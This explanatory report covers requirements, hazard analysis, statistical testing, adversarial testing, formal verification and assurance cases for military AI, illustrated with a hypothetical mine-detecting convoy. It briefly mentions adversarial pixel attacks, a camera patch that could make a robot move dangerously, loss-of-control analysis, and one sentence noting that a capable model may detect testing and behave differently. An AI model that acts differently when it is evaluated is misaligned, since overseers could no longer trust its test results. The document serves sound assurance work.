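Pentagon policy requires AI to be responsible, traceable, reliable and governable, but the Department admits that metrics for these principles "are not well established". Programmes can still test parts of them, such as whether an operator can switch the system off in time.

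### Hazard analysis of one control loop

The requirements so far assume that the convoy is safe if the detector and the operator perform well enough. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding what else could go wrong. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part is broken. Safety engineers and designers use it, preferably before the design is fixed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

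The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. For the convoy, the losses are death or injury, damage to the vehicle, and failure to deliver the supplies. One hazard is that the vehicle comes within 2 metres of a mine (H1). Another is that it stands still where an enemy can fire on it (H2). A detector failure is not a hazard, because it is a possible cause and concerns only one part of the system.

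Next they draw the control loop. The stop controller receives the detector's reports and the wheel speed. It uses these to maintain a process model, its internal picture of the situation, which here is either "mine ahead" or "track clear". If the model is "mine ahead", the controller sends a stop command to the brakes, the vehicle slows, and the camera and wheel sensors supply new readings.

In the third step, the analysts go through the four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

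| Way of going wrong | Stop command in the convoy | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No command although a mine lies ahead | H1 |
| Given when it should not be | Stop for a stone while the vehicle is in enemy view | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | Command when the mine is already closer than 4.7 metres | H1 |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | Brakes released before the operator has checked the picture | H1 |

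Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each row. The detector might miss the mine, but the existing requirement already covers that. For the last row, suppose the network correctly reports a mine near the top of the picture, and the controller applies the brakes. Braking makes the nose of the vehicle dip, so the camera points lower and the mine leaves the picture. The network now correctly reports no mine, so the controller changes its model to "track clear" and releases the brakes.

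The remedy here is a new requirement: once the detector has reported a mine, the controller shall keep the brakes on until the operator clears the alarm. No part has broken down, and a more accurate network would not help. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the same kind of fault in a spacecraft. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, the sensors register this as a touchdown, and the computer shuts off the thruster while the craft is still in the air.

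STPA is a worst-case analysis and gives no probabilities. It can show that the convoy might roll towards a mine, but not how often, so engineers need both STPA and the numerical requirements.

### Data specifications, datasheets and model cards

Since a network learns its behaviour from examples, the requirement also determines what data the developers must collect. For the convoy, they need pictures of all five types of mine, new and weathered, on sand and on gravel, in both kinds of light, at distances of 5 metres or more. They also need many pictures of tracks with stones, tins and old tyres but no mines, so that the network can learn what a false alarm looks like. They should keep some tracks only for testing, because a network might otherwise do well in tests by recognising a familiar stretch of road.

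The Department distinguishes between verifying and validating such data. Verification checks whether the data are fit for training and testing, for example whether the labels are correct, there are enough data and nobody has tampered with them. Validation checks whether the data suit the mission. Ten thousand correctly labelled pictures of mines on asphalt would pass most of verification but fail validation.

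A datasheet, or data card, records where a dataset came from, when and why it was collected, what its labels mean, how the developers altered it and its known limitations. A model card describes the trained model: its purpose, intended users, training data, measured performance and known weaknesses. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023) adds an evaluation card, which records the methods, conditions and results of each test. The owner or provider of the data supplies the data card. The test team reviews the data and model cards and updates the evaluation card whenever either changes.

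In the convoy, the data card might show that all the low-sun pictures come from one evening on one gravel track. The testers would then know to test carefully on sand in low sun. The model card should prevent someone from fitting the same network to a drone, from which mines look quite different. The evaluation card should prevent anyone from relying on the previous version's results to put a retrained version into service.

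A buyer may not receive any of this without asking for it in the contract. Contractors sometimes regard their training data, especially synthetic data, as valuable intellectual property. The Department suggests inviting bids with different degrees of data sharing, so that a programme can weigh the price of access against the cost of additional testing. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found no AI-specific guidance for buying major systems with embedded AI.

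### Keeping the links in one model

By now the convoy has an operating domain, several requirements, a hazard analysis, a dataset and three cards. If someone mounts the camera half a metre higher, several of these go out of date. If they are kept in separate documents, an engineer has to remember which ones are affected. Model-based systems engineering links the requirements, structure and tests in one digital model, so the engineer can trace the camera to the detection requirement, the pictures and the tests to repeat.

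SEPTAR (Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right), which MITRE developed for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, shows when each artifact should appear. Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, describe five stages:

1. **Requirements.** Users and specialists try prototypes, derive requirements from the mission, and find out what training data exist.
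2. **Acquisition strategy.** The buyer secures rights to the data and the model, and access to the cards.
3. **Development.** The developers test the model as a component and share the results with government testers.
4. **Testing.** Testers examine the complete system, including how well people work with it.
5. **Deployment and sustainment.** The operators' organisation collects data, watches for declining performance and updates the model.

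To show how a digital model supports this, Pomales and colleagues added an AI planner to an existing Army Research Laboratory model of an autonomous ground vehicle. The model is written in SysML, a standard graphical language for systems engineering. Its block diagrams show which data enter and leave the AI component, so a tester knows what to vary and what to measure. Parametric diagrams contain the limits on the component's performance and the conditions it must handle, and a tester can compare those conditions with the training data. Requirements diagrams mark the requirements that exist only because the design uses AI, and activity diagrams separate the AI's steps from human decisions. For the convoy, a tester could start at "96% in low sun on sand" and follow the links to the pictures, the 74 mines, the result, and the accepted rate of mine strikes on which the 96% is based.

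A link shows only that someone connected two items, and the pictures at the other end may still be poor. Pomales and colleagues themselves note that a model of the system does not replace rigorous testing of its behaviour. They list measuring the utility of each recommendation for testers as future work, and their briefing contains no results on whether the diagrams helped anyone to find a fault. (Evidence on model-based engineering in general comes from other programmes.)

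There is just as little evidence on datasheets and model cards. In 2023, according to MITRE, the Pentagon's developmental testing office was still looking for four or five programmes to try the guidance. Neither MITRE briefing reports how many cards developers complete, how many testers read them or how often a card changes a test plan. The Department calls a detailed model card "a positive indicator for contractor performance and process maturity". That is plausible, but careful contractors may simply be better at both paperwork and engineering.

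A single document may not suit every reader. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), which covers a September 2025 workshop, describes assurance templates that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had developed for readers with different expertise. A commander may need only the operating domain and the two error rates, while a tester needs the history of every label.

### Language models and agents

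The main objection to this approach is that it suits a mine detector much better than a language model. People can ask a language model about anything, in any words, and an agent (a model that acts through other software) may receive tasks its developers never imagined. Nobody can list all these conditions or say how often each will occur. The Department's 2025 guidebook leaves the testing issues of generative AI to later releases.

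Vision systems also have this difficulty. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, says that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating domain. They can't describe every possible picture of a runway, but they can set limits for the aircraft as a whole, such as its position, speed and the weather. The same approach works for some agents. Suppose an agent orders spare parts for the convoy. Mechanics may word their requests in endless ways, but an order consists of a part number, a quantity and a price, and engineers can limit all three.

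Another answer is to start with the possible losses, as STPA does. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software with machine-learning components, starting with the people affected and what they could lose. For the parts agent, the analysts would ask what happens if it orders nothing, orders the wrong part, orders too late or keeps ordering. They can do this without predicting any of the messages. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to controllers that learn by trial and error, because the usual steps assume engineered components.

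Two further works apply the method to cases in which people lose control of an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) traces many scenarios to a controller with a wrong or incomplete picture of the process it controls. The controller may be a person, such as a supervisor who does not step in because they believe an agent is still drafting an order that it has already sent.

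These replies are persuasive for systems with few possible actions, such as the parts agent. But an agent that can run any command on a computer has as many possible actions as there are commands, so the list of unsafe actions is as open-ended as the list of inputs. Engineers can shorten the list of unsafe actions by removing permissions, but the agent then loses some of the usefulness that made them choose a general one. Deriving the domain from data is also difficult, because the method of Christensen and colleagues needs conditions expressed as continuous numbers, such as altitude or speed, and a mechanic's request doesn't come in that form.

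The replies also help more with safety than with performance. Engineers can require that the parts agent never spend more than a set amount without approval, whatever anyone writes to it. But to require that it get 96% of orders right, they still need to know what mechanics typically ask for, and they have to check again when that changes.

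## What testing and proof can establish about a learned component

The convoy's detector must find at least 96% of mines, and its testers must show this with 95% confidence. One suitable test was to find 74 mines out of 74. If a component succeeds in each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent, it succeeds in all n trials with probability Rⁿ. A detector with an R of 0.96 would therefore find all 74 mines in 4.9% of such tests, and a worse detector would do so less often. If the detector finds all 74, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 96% of mines like these.

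In general, n trials without a failure show a reliability of R at 95% confidence when Rⁿ is at most 0.05:

| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 96% | 74 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as many trials. To show 99% reliability, testers need 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one fails.

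Good components also often fail tests that allow no failures. A detector that finds 99% of mines has only a 48% chance of finding all 74. The convoy's testers repeat the test for four combinations of ground and light, so the detector has about a 5% chance of passing all four, even without counting false alarms. A fairer test would use more mines and allow a few misses.

The calculation supports a conclusion about service only under four premises:

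1. The trials resemble use.
2. The trials are independent of each other.
3. The system in service is the one that the testers tried.
4. The testers recognise every failure.

### How the premises fail

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a component and the data it receives in service. If only the mix of known conditions changes, for example when a convoy drives more often in low sun, testers who measured reliability in each condition separately can recalculate the overall reliability, but they cannot do this for conditions they never tested. Suppose a component is 99.9% reliable in the tested conditions, but 1% of cases in service are of a new kind. If it fails in all of those, its overall reliability is 98.9%, and it fails about eleven times as often as it did in testing.

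The shift can be large even when the task stays the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for small networks that one research team trained to recognise German road signs. The most accurate network correctly classified 96.5% of German pictures, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the team kept only sign types that also occur in the German data. It made five times as many errors on Chinese signs as on German ones, and no amount of further testing in Germany would have revealed this. In war the shift may be deliberate, since an enemy who learns that a detector misses one type of mine will lay more of that type.

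The National Academies want military platforms to record sensor data in a form that developers can use for retraining. Some makers of autonomous vehicles save mainly the data from moments when the AI's output differs from the driver's action, which leaves less to sort. Such records help to repair the first premise after a shift, but people have to survive the shift before developers can use the records to retrain the component. Units near the front may also lack the bandwidth to send the data back.

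Frames from a camera may not be independent trials. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 frames take 100 seconds to film. If the film shows 20 mines, and success depends mostly on the mine and the light, the test amounts to about 20 trials, which is enough to show a reliability of 86% but not 99.9%. Developers can also spoil a test set by reusing it. If they adjust the network each time they see the results, later versions partly fit the test, and their scores rise more than their performance in service.

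The third premise fails whenever the model is retrained. Strictly, each new version needs its own 2,995 trials, so monthly releases would need about 36,000 a year. Running new versions on old recordings takes much less effort, but it reuses the test set. The National Academies expect testers to evaluate each new model in the earlier conditions and the newly observed ones. The system around the model can also change while the model stays the same, as with Beling's repaired machine.

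Finally, testers who place the mines themselves know when the detector misses one. On a real track, nobody may notice a missed mine that the wheels happen to avoid. If testers notice only 80% of failures, at random, they need 373 clean trials instead of 299 to show 99% reliability. If they overlook the same kind of failure every time, more trials don't help. For example, people who label the test pictures by eye will mark a well-hidden mine as bare ground, and the detector's failure to find it will be scored as correct.

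### Failures too rare to test for

For some systems even a perfect test would take too long. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. With n copies on test, testers would expect to wait 10 billion hours divided by n for the first failure:

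| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also weak evidence. To show the required rate at 95% confidence, the test must run without failures for about three times as long, or some 340 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that complex systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

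They were writing about conventional software, but this part of their argument applies equally to a neural network because they treat the program as a black box. They also assume a constant failure rate and trials that match real operation, so the argument is optimistic about learned components.

Butler and Finelli considered whether fixing faults during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Retraining a network is even less promising, because it can introduce new failures as well as remove old ones.

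One exception is a system that receives only one input a day. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to finish in 1.3 years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

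Modest levels of reliability are still useful. Pai's taxiing system is allowed to miss at most 2 "No Entry" signs in 10,000 taxi operations. About 15,000 independent operations without a miss would show that it meets this limit, and a fleet of aircraft could complete that many. Designers can therefore make testing feasible by requiring less of the learned component and relying on other parts of the system for the rest.

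### Choosing combinations of conditions

Testers can estimate how often a component fails in ordinary use by running random trials. To find out where it fails, they have to choose trials deliberately, because even ten conditions with two values each, such as sand or gravel, produce 1,024 combinations.

Combinatorial testing rests on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few conditions at once. Testers then choose a small set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. For three conditions in the convoy, four tests are enough instead of eight:

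| Test | Ground | Light | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sand | Full daylight | New |
| 2 | Sand | Low sun | Weathered |
| 3 | Gravel | Full daylight | Weathered |
| 4 | Gravel | Low sun | New |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. For ten such conditions, six well-chosen tests cover every pair. But the four tests above would miss a failure that occurs only with weathered mines on gravel in low sun. A single success in a combination is also weak evidence for a learned component, because its failures may be scattered among similar pictures. Testers can use the combinations to choose which conditions to test, but they still need many mines in each combination to measure a failure rate.

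Pictures also differ in ways that nobody has listed. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes Input Domain Coverage, in which a second network reduces each picture to a few numerical features and testers count how many combinations of these features their pictures contain. Kim and colleagues report that this count correlates strongly with fault detection. However, a feature the network finds may not correspond to anything an engineer could name in a requirement.

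### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing uses an algorithm to search for inputs that make the component fail. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly and sets a limit on how much each pixel may change. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, returns any pixel that has passed the limit to that limit, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner method instead searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

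A failure found this way is real, at least for that input. But testers can't put such results into the formula for R, because the algorithm selected the inputs for their difficulty. If 10 of 1,000 searches find a failure, the failure rate in service may be far above or far below 1%. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that there are no failures. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark whose makers hid failures where projected gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

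Adversarial changes to an image may also be unlike anything the system meets in service. No one will alter each pixel of the convoy's camera image by a different tiny amount unless an enemy gets into the software. Kim and colleagues warn that a team that tests only with adversarial pictures may miss failures on ordinary but difficult ones. Searching a simulator for failures across different sun angles, dust levels and camera heights would be more relevant to the convoy, if the simulator is realistic enough.

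### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, since a line that no test reaches may contain an undetected fault. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network because a single picture runs almost every line of code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

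Neuron coverage depends on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons. With a threshold of 0, four of them count as active and coverage is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only one active and reduces coverage to 17%. Coverage also varies a lot between networks. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, the same 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits covered 58% of one network's neurons and 84% of another's.

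For neuron coverage to be useful, test sets with higher coverage should find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by changing two adversarial methods so that they also increased coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car, and compared coverage with the share of attacks that succeeded. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images look less natural.

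Other studies found much the same:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports weak negative correlations, between −0.16 and −0.29, of neuron coverage with one measure of robustness.
- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with a more demanding measure, sign-sign coverage. Across 200 test sets, its correlation with the share of adversarial pictures was −0.54.
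- *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which a search guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than a gradient-based search.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the adversarial search in early coverage-guided tests probably found the many faults reported, and that coverage contributed little. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), calls the evidence generally discouraging.

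Kim and colleagues object that most of these studies count adversarial images as faults. A test set of only strange cases may find many faults and still cover little of the network's normal behaviour, just as one well-aimed software test can find a bug while running few lines. The weak correlations therefore don't rule out coverage as a rough measure of breadth.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) partly avoids this objection because it counts ordinary mistakes. The study grouped similar misclassified pictures and treated each group as one fault. To check the grouping, it retrained a network on most of the pictures in one group. The network then correctly classified 67% of the remaining pictures in that group, but only 28% of those in other groups. For a network that classifies photographs, neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the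 number of faults found. For one that reads digits, the correlation was just under 0.3, and only in the larger test sets. A measure of how much the pictures differ from each other did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.37 for both networks.

Newer measures have their own problems. Neural Coverage, from 2023, is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim and colleagues show that its value can fall when testers add tests. If a neuron's outputs are +10 and −10, their variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Neural Coverage therefore includes only increases, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and in experiments it fell by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't tell when they have done enough.

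A buyer should not accept a neuron coverage percentage as evidence of reliability. Varied test data has better support, though the correlations are modest.

### Proving a property of a small network

Testing examines one input at a time, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region. The Department of Defense recommends formal verification as a complement to physical tests.

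Suppose a vehicle measures the distance to an obstacle with a camera and a radar, and a tiny network makes it brake gently when they disagree. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The output, y = h₁ + h₂, is the braking in metres per second squared. Because another vehicle follows closely behind, y must never exceed 1.5. Testers could try a million pairs of measurements without seeing a violation, and infinitely many pairs would remain untested.

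A verifier can start with the ranges. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁. After the negative values become zero, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this range doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, since the calculation let both neurons reach 1 at once, which is impossible.

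The verifier now splits the region into two cases. Where x₁ is at least as large as x₂, h₂ is zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Where x₂ is larger, h₁ is zero and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the region, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the limit had been 0.8, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the braking is 1.

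This method is called branch and bound. Each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ of them. Verifiers therefore try to find tighter bounds before they split. One way is to keep each bound as a formula in the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applied to both neurons, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

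The inputs cancel, so the verifier can complete the proof without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best current tools combine such linear bounds with branch and bound, and run on graphics processors.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Each network scores five turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Checking a single property on a single network took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

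In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks, with a limit of under two minutes for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the proofs. A team that retrains such a network can therefore repeat every proof the same day, which is a practical advantage over testing.

Tools can now prove some properties of much larger networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allow only a single pixel to change. The best tool solved only 38 of 60 checks that the organisers had chosen to cover a range of difficulty. No tool proved any property of the road-sign networks, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases. A network can therefore be 96% accurate on ordinary pictures and still change its answer after small changes to the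 pixels.

Verifiers are programs and can also be wrong. Of the 13 tools, 8 gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and an early prototype made 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its makers call it "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote much of the program.

An incorrect proof can also go unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and count a proof as correct unless someone finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 checks of two image transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks, but the benchmark's makers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so a result very close to a limit may differ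 between the proof and the vehicle. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Proof works well for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation in numbers. Nobody can write a formula for all the pictures that contain a mine, so verifiers of image networks usually prove local robustness. This means that the network gives the same answer, right or wrong, when the pixels of one particular picture change slightly.

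The regions can be extremely small. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Even when the changes are small, training a network to be robust to them can lower its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks trained to tolerate changes in each pixel's brightness. The one trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that the answer stays correct for 66.0%. For the one trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

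Some researchers put an image generator in front of the network so that a proof can cover more realistic changes. One benchmark does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and a proof covers every image the generator can produce from them. The proof doesn't cover wet tarmac, for example, if the generator can't produce images of it.

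Collins Aerospace contributed networks that use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One property checked was that small changes in a few readings should not alter the estimate much, and another was that the estimate should move in the expected direction as the readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. But proofs like these would not have caught Beling's problem, because a model can meet both properties and still be wrong about a repaired machine.

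A proof about a network also does not cover the rest of the system. In the braking example, the proof holds even if the radar is badly mounted, the brakes are worn or the limit of 1.5 is wrong. The proof replaces testing for one narrow question, but the others still require tests of the complete vehicle.

### Language models and agents

Researchers have barely begun to verify language models. The two transformers in the 2026 competition were image classifiers with two or three layers. Their makers had kept them small so that verifiers could handle them. The safeNLP benchmark deals with language, but its networks are small filters, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate other versions of the sentence with the same meaning and draw the smallest box that contains all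 the resulting points. The verifier must then prove that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

Two tools settled all 1,080 checks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some counterexamples may be harmless, since a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof doesn't cover wordings that fall outside the box, or anything the language model might write.

Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 have therefore had to rely mostly on trials for language models and agents. If the agent that orders spare parts for the convoy handles 299 requests without a wrong order, its testers have shown 99% reliability, but again only under the four premises.

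Test requests must resemble those mechanics will send. Engineers who invent requests tend to write more clearly than a mechanic in a hurry, and mechanics will change how they write once they are used to the agent. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so it makes sense to repeat a request that may succeed once and fail the next time. But repeated runs of the same request may not be independent. If success depends mostly on the request, 299 runs made up of 13 requests repeated 23 times each show a reliability of only 79% for new requests. Testers should also measure success on complete tasks, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, will complete only 82% of 20-step tasks.

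New versions may arrive every few weeks, and each needs new trials. Frequent testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will eventually pass by chance. A version that falls just short of the requirement has a 5% chance of passing. If a team submits 14 such versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 51%, even if each is tested on fresh requests. Teams can reduce this risk by requiring more trials of a version that follows several failures.

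The number of trials is a smaller problem for this agent than for a flight control system. The agent is close to the exception that Butler and Finelli found, a slow system that testers can run quickly. Showing 99.99% reliability takes 29,956 requests. At ten seconds each, that is 83 hours on one computer, or less than an hour on a hundred.

Recognising failures is harder. An automatic grader is fast, but if it is another language model, it may make the same mistakes as the agent. A person who needs one minute to check an order would take about 500 hours to check them all. With a new version every month, checking the orders is full-time work for three people.

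## Assurance cases and certification

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. For the convoy's mine detector, the evidence includes test results, data cards and a hazard analysis. Each covers part of the question of whether the convoy may use the detector, and the assurance case shows how they fit together. Engineers call an assurance case that deals only with safety a safety case. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways. Aviation authorities have instead mostly prescribed the work that developers must do and then checked that they did it.

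### A case for the mine detector

The engineers start with the top claim that a convoy with this system, travelling by day on dry sand or gravel tracks at up to 10 km/h, hits a mine on at most 1 trip in 100. They then divide this claim into sub-claims narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector reports at least 96% of mines while they are 5 metres or more ahead | It found all 74 mines in each of the four combinations of ground and light |
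| Operators wrongly dismiss at most 1% of correct alarms | They dismissed none of 299 correct alarms in a trial |
| After an alarm, the vehicle stops short of the mine and stays there until the operator clears the alarm | Braking trials and the hazard analysis of the control loop |
| Convoys use the system only inside its operating domain | Drivers' instructions, and perhaps a monitor that warns of dust or darkness |
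| The version in service is the one that testers tried | The evaluation card and a check of the installed software |

The argument also rests on assumptions, for example that at most one convoy in five meets a mine and that all the mines are of the five listed types. The engineers write these assumptions down, because the argument fails if any of them is false.

Next, the engineers check that the sub-claims together support the top claim. If the detector finds 96% of mines and operators wrongly dismiss 1% of the alarms, the chance of a strike is 0.2 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.99), or 0.00992 per trip. That is within the limit of 0.01, but it leaves almost no allowance for braking failures. The vehicle would have to stop in time after 99.96% of correct alarms, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 7,100 stops without a failure. Checking each requirement separately would probably not have revealed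 this problem. If the engineers raise the detector's requirement to 97%, the vehicle only has to stop in time after 98.9% of correct alarms, which takes 278 stops to show, but the testers need 99 mines for each combination instead of 74.

A good case also includes the arguments against it. A reviewer might object to the operator trial if, say, half its alarms were real, because the proportion in service could be much lower. The requirement allows ten false alarms on a 20 km trip, so 100 trips could bring 1,000 false alarms and only about 19 correct ones. An operator who has just looked at 50 stones and old tins in a row may not look closely at the next picture. A trial with realistic proportions would need some 15,500 false alarms as well as the 299 real ones, and checking them all at two minutes each would take about 530 hours. The 1% figure has little support until the engineers run this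 trial, reduce the false alarms or weaken the claim.

The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. In an assurance case, engineers have to explain why they think a particular measure does correlate, and a reviewer can then disagree with a specific step in their argument.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The convoy's case has only one line about the learned component. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021, expands that line into a case of its own. It has six stages, and for each of them York provides a pattern, which is an argument with blanks for the details of the system:

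1. **Scoping.** The engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and take over the safety requirements that the system's designers gave the component. For the convoy, this is the 96% at 5 metres.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into requirements for the model. Some concern performance, such as the share of mines found, and others concern robustness, such as finding them despite dust or a tilted camera.
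3. **Data management.** They specify what the data must contain, collect the data, and justify any gaps. They keep separate sets for development and for verification.
4. **Model learning.** They choose a type of model, train it, test it internally and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Model verification.** They check the model against its requirements, by testing or formal proof, with data that had no part in its development.
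6. **Model deployment.** They install the model in the vehicle, test the two together, and plan for the errors that remain.

The stages depend on one another, so engineers may have to return to the data if verification fails. The patterns make it harder to forget a step, such as explaining why the pictures of weathered mines are sufficient. But a team can fill in a pattern mechanically, like any other form.

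AMLAS also relies on a safety analysis of the entire system. If the designers overlook a hazard, such as the nose dip that made the convoy's controller release the brakes, they will not give the component a requirement that addresses it, and the hazard remains even if the AMLAS case is flawless. York has a companion method for complete autonomous systems.

### A framework for US defence

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose assurance cases for all kinds of military AI. The top claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This claim covers usefulness as well as safety, so a mine detector that stops for every stone would not satisfy it.

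The work has three phases. To prepare, the developers describe the need, the system, its AI components and any foreseeable misuse. They then write the sub-claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it. Making these decisions before the results arrive makes it harder to lower the standard later. To establish assurance, the developers repeat a cycle in which they assess the system, analyse the results, improve the system and check that the improvement worked. The cycle ends when the stakeholders accept the top-level case. To maintain assurance, the system's owners monitor it in service, control its versions and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they find an unexpected risk. Kapusta and colleagues expect retraining to be a common type of change.

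They want a single argument because separate offices can each approve a system that has a weakness none of them checked for. In their example, security testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, but neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by placing a specially designed patch in view of its camera. Separate reviews also repeat tests and produce several slightly different reports on the same system.

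Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of risk or performance, and leave the methods and roles to each programme. They define an "assured" system as one whose stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Because this definition depends on the stakeholders' judgement, a system can be assured without being trustworthy if its reviewers are careless.

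They also expect the framework to get AI into service faster, mainly because developers will know what they have to show. They report no trial of this, and write that programmes need more detail to apply the framework.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

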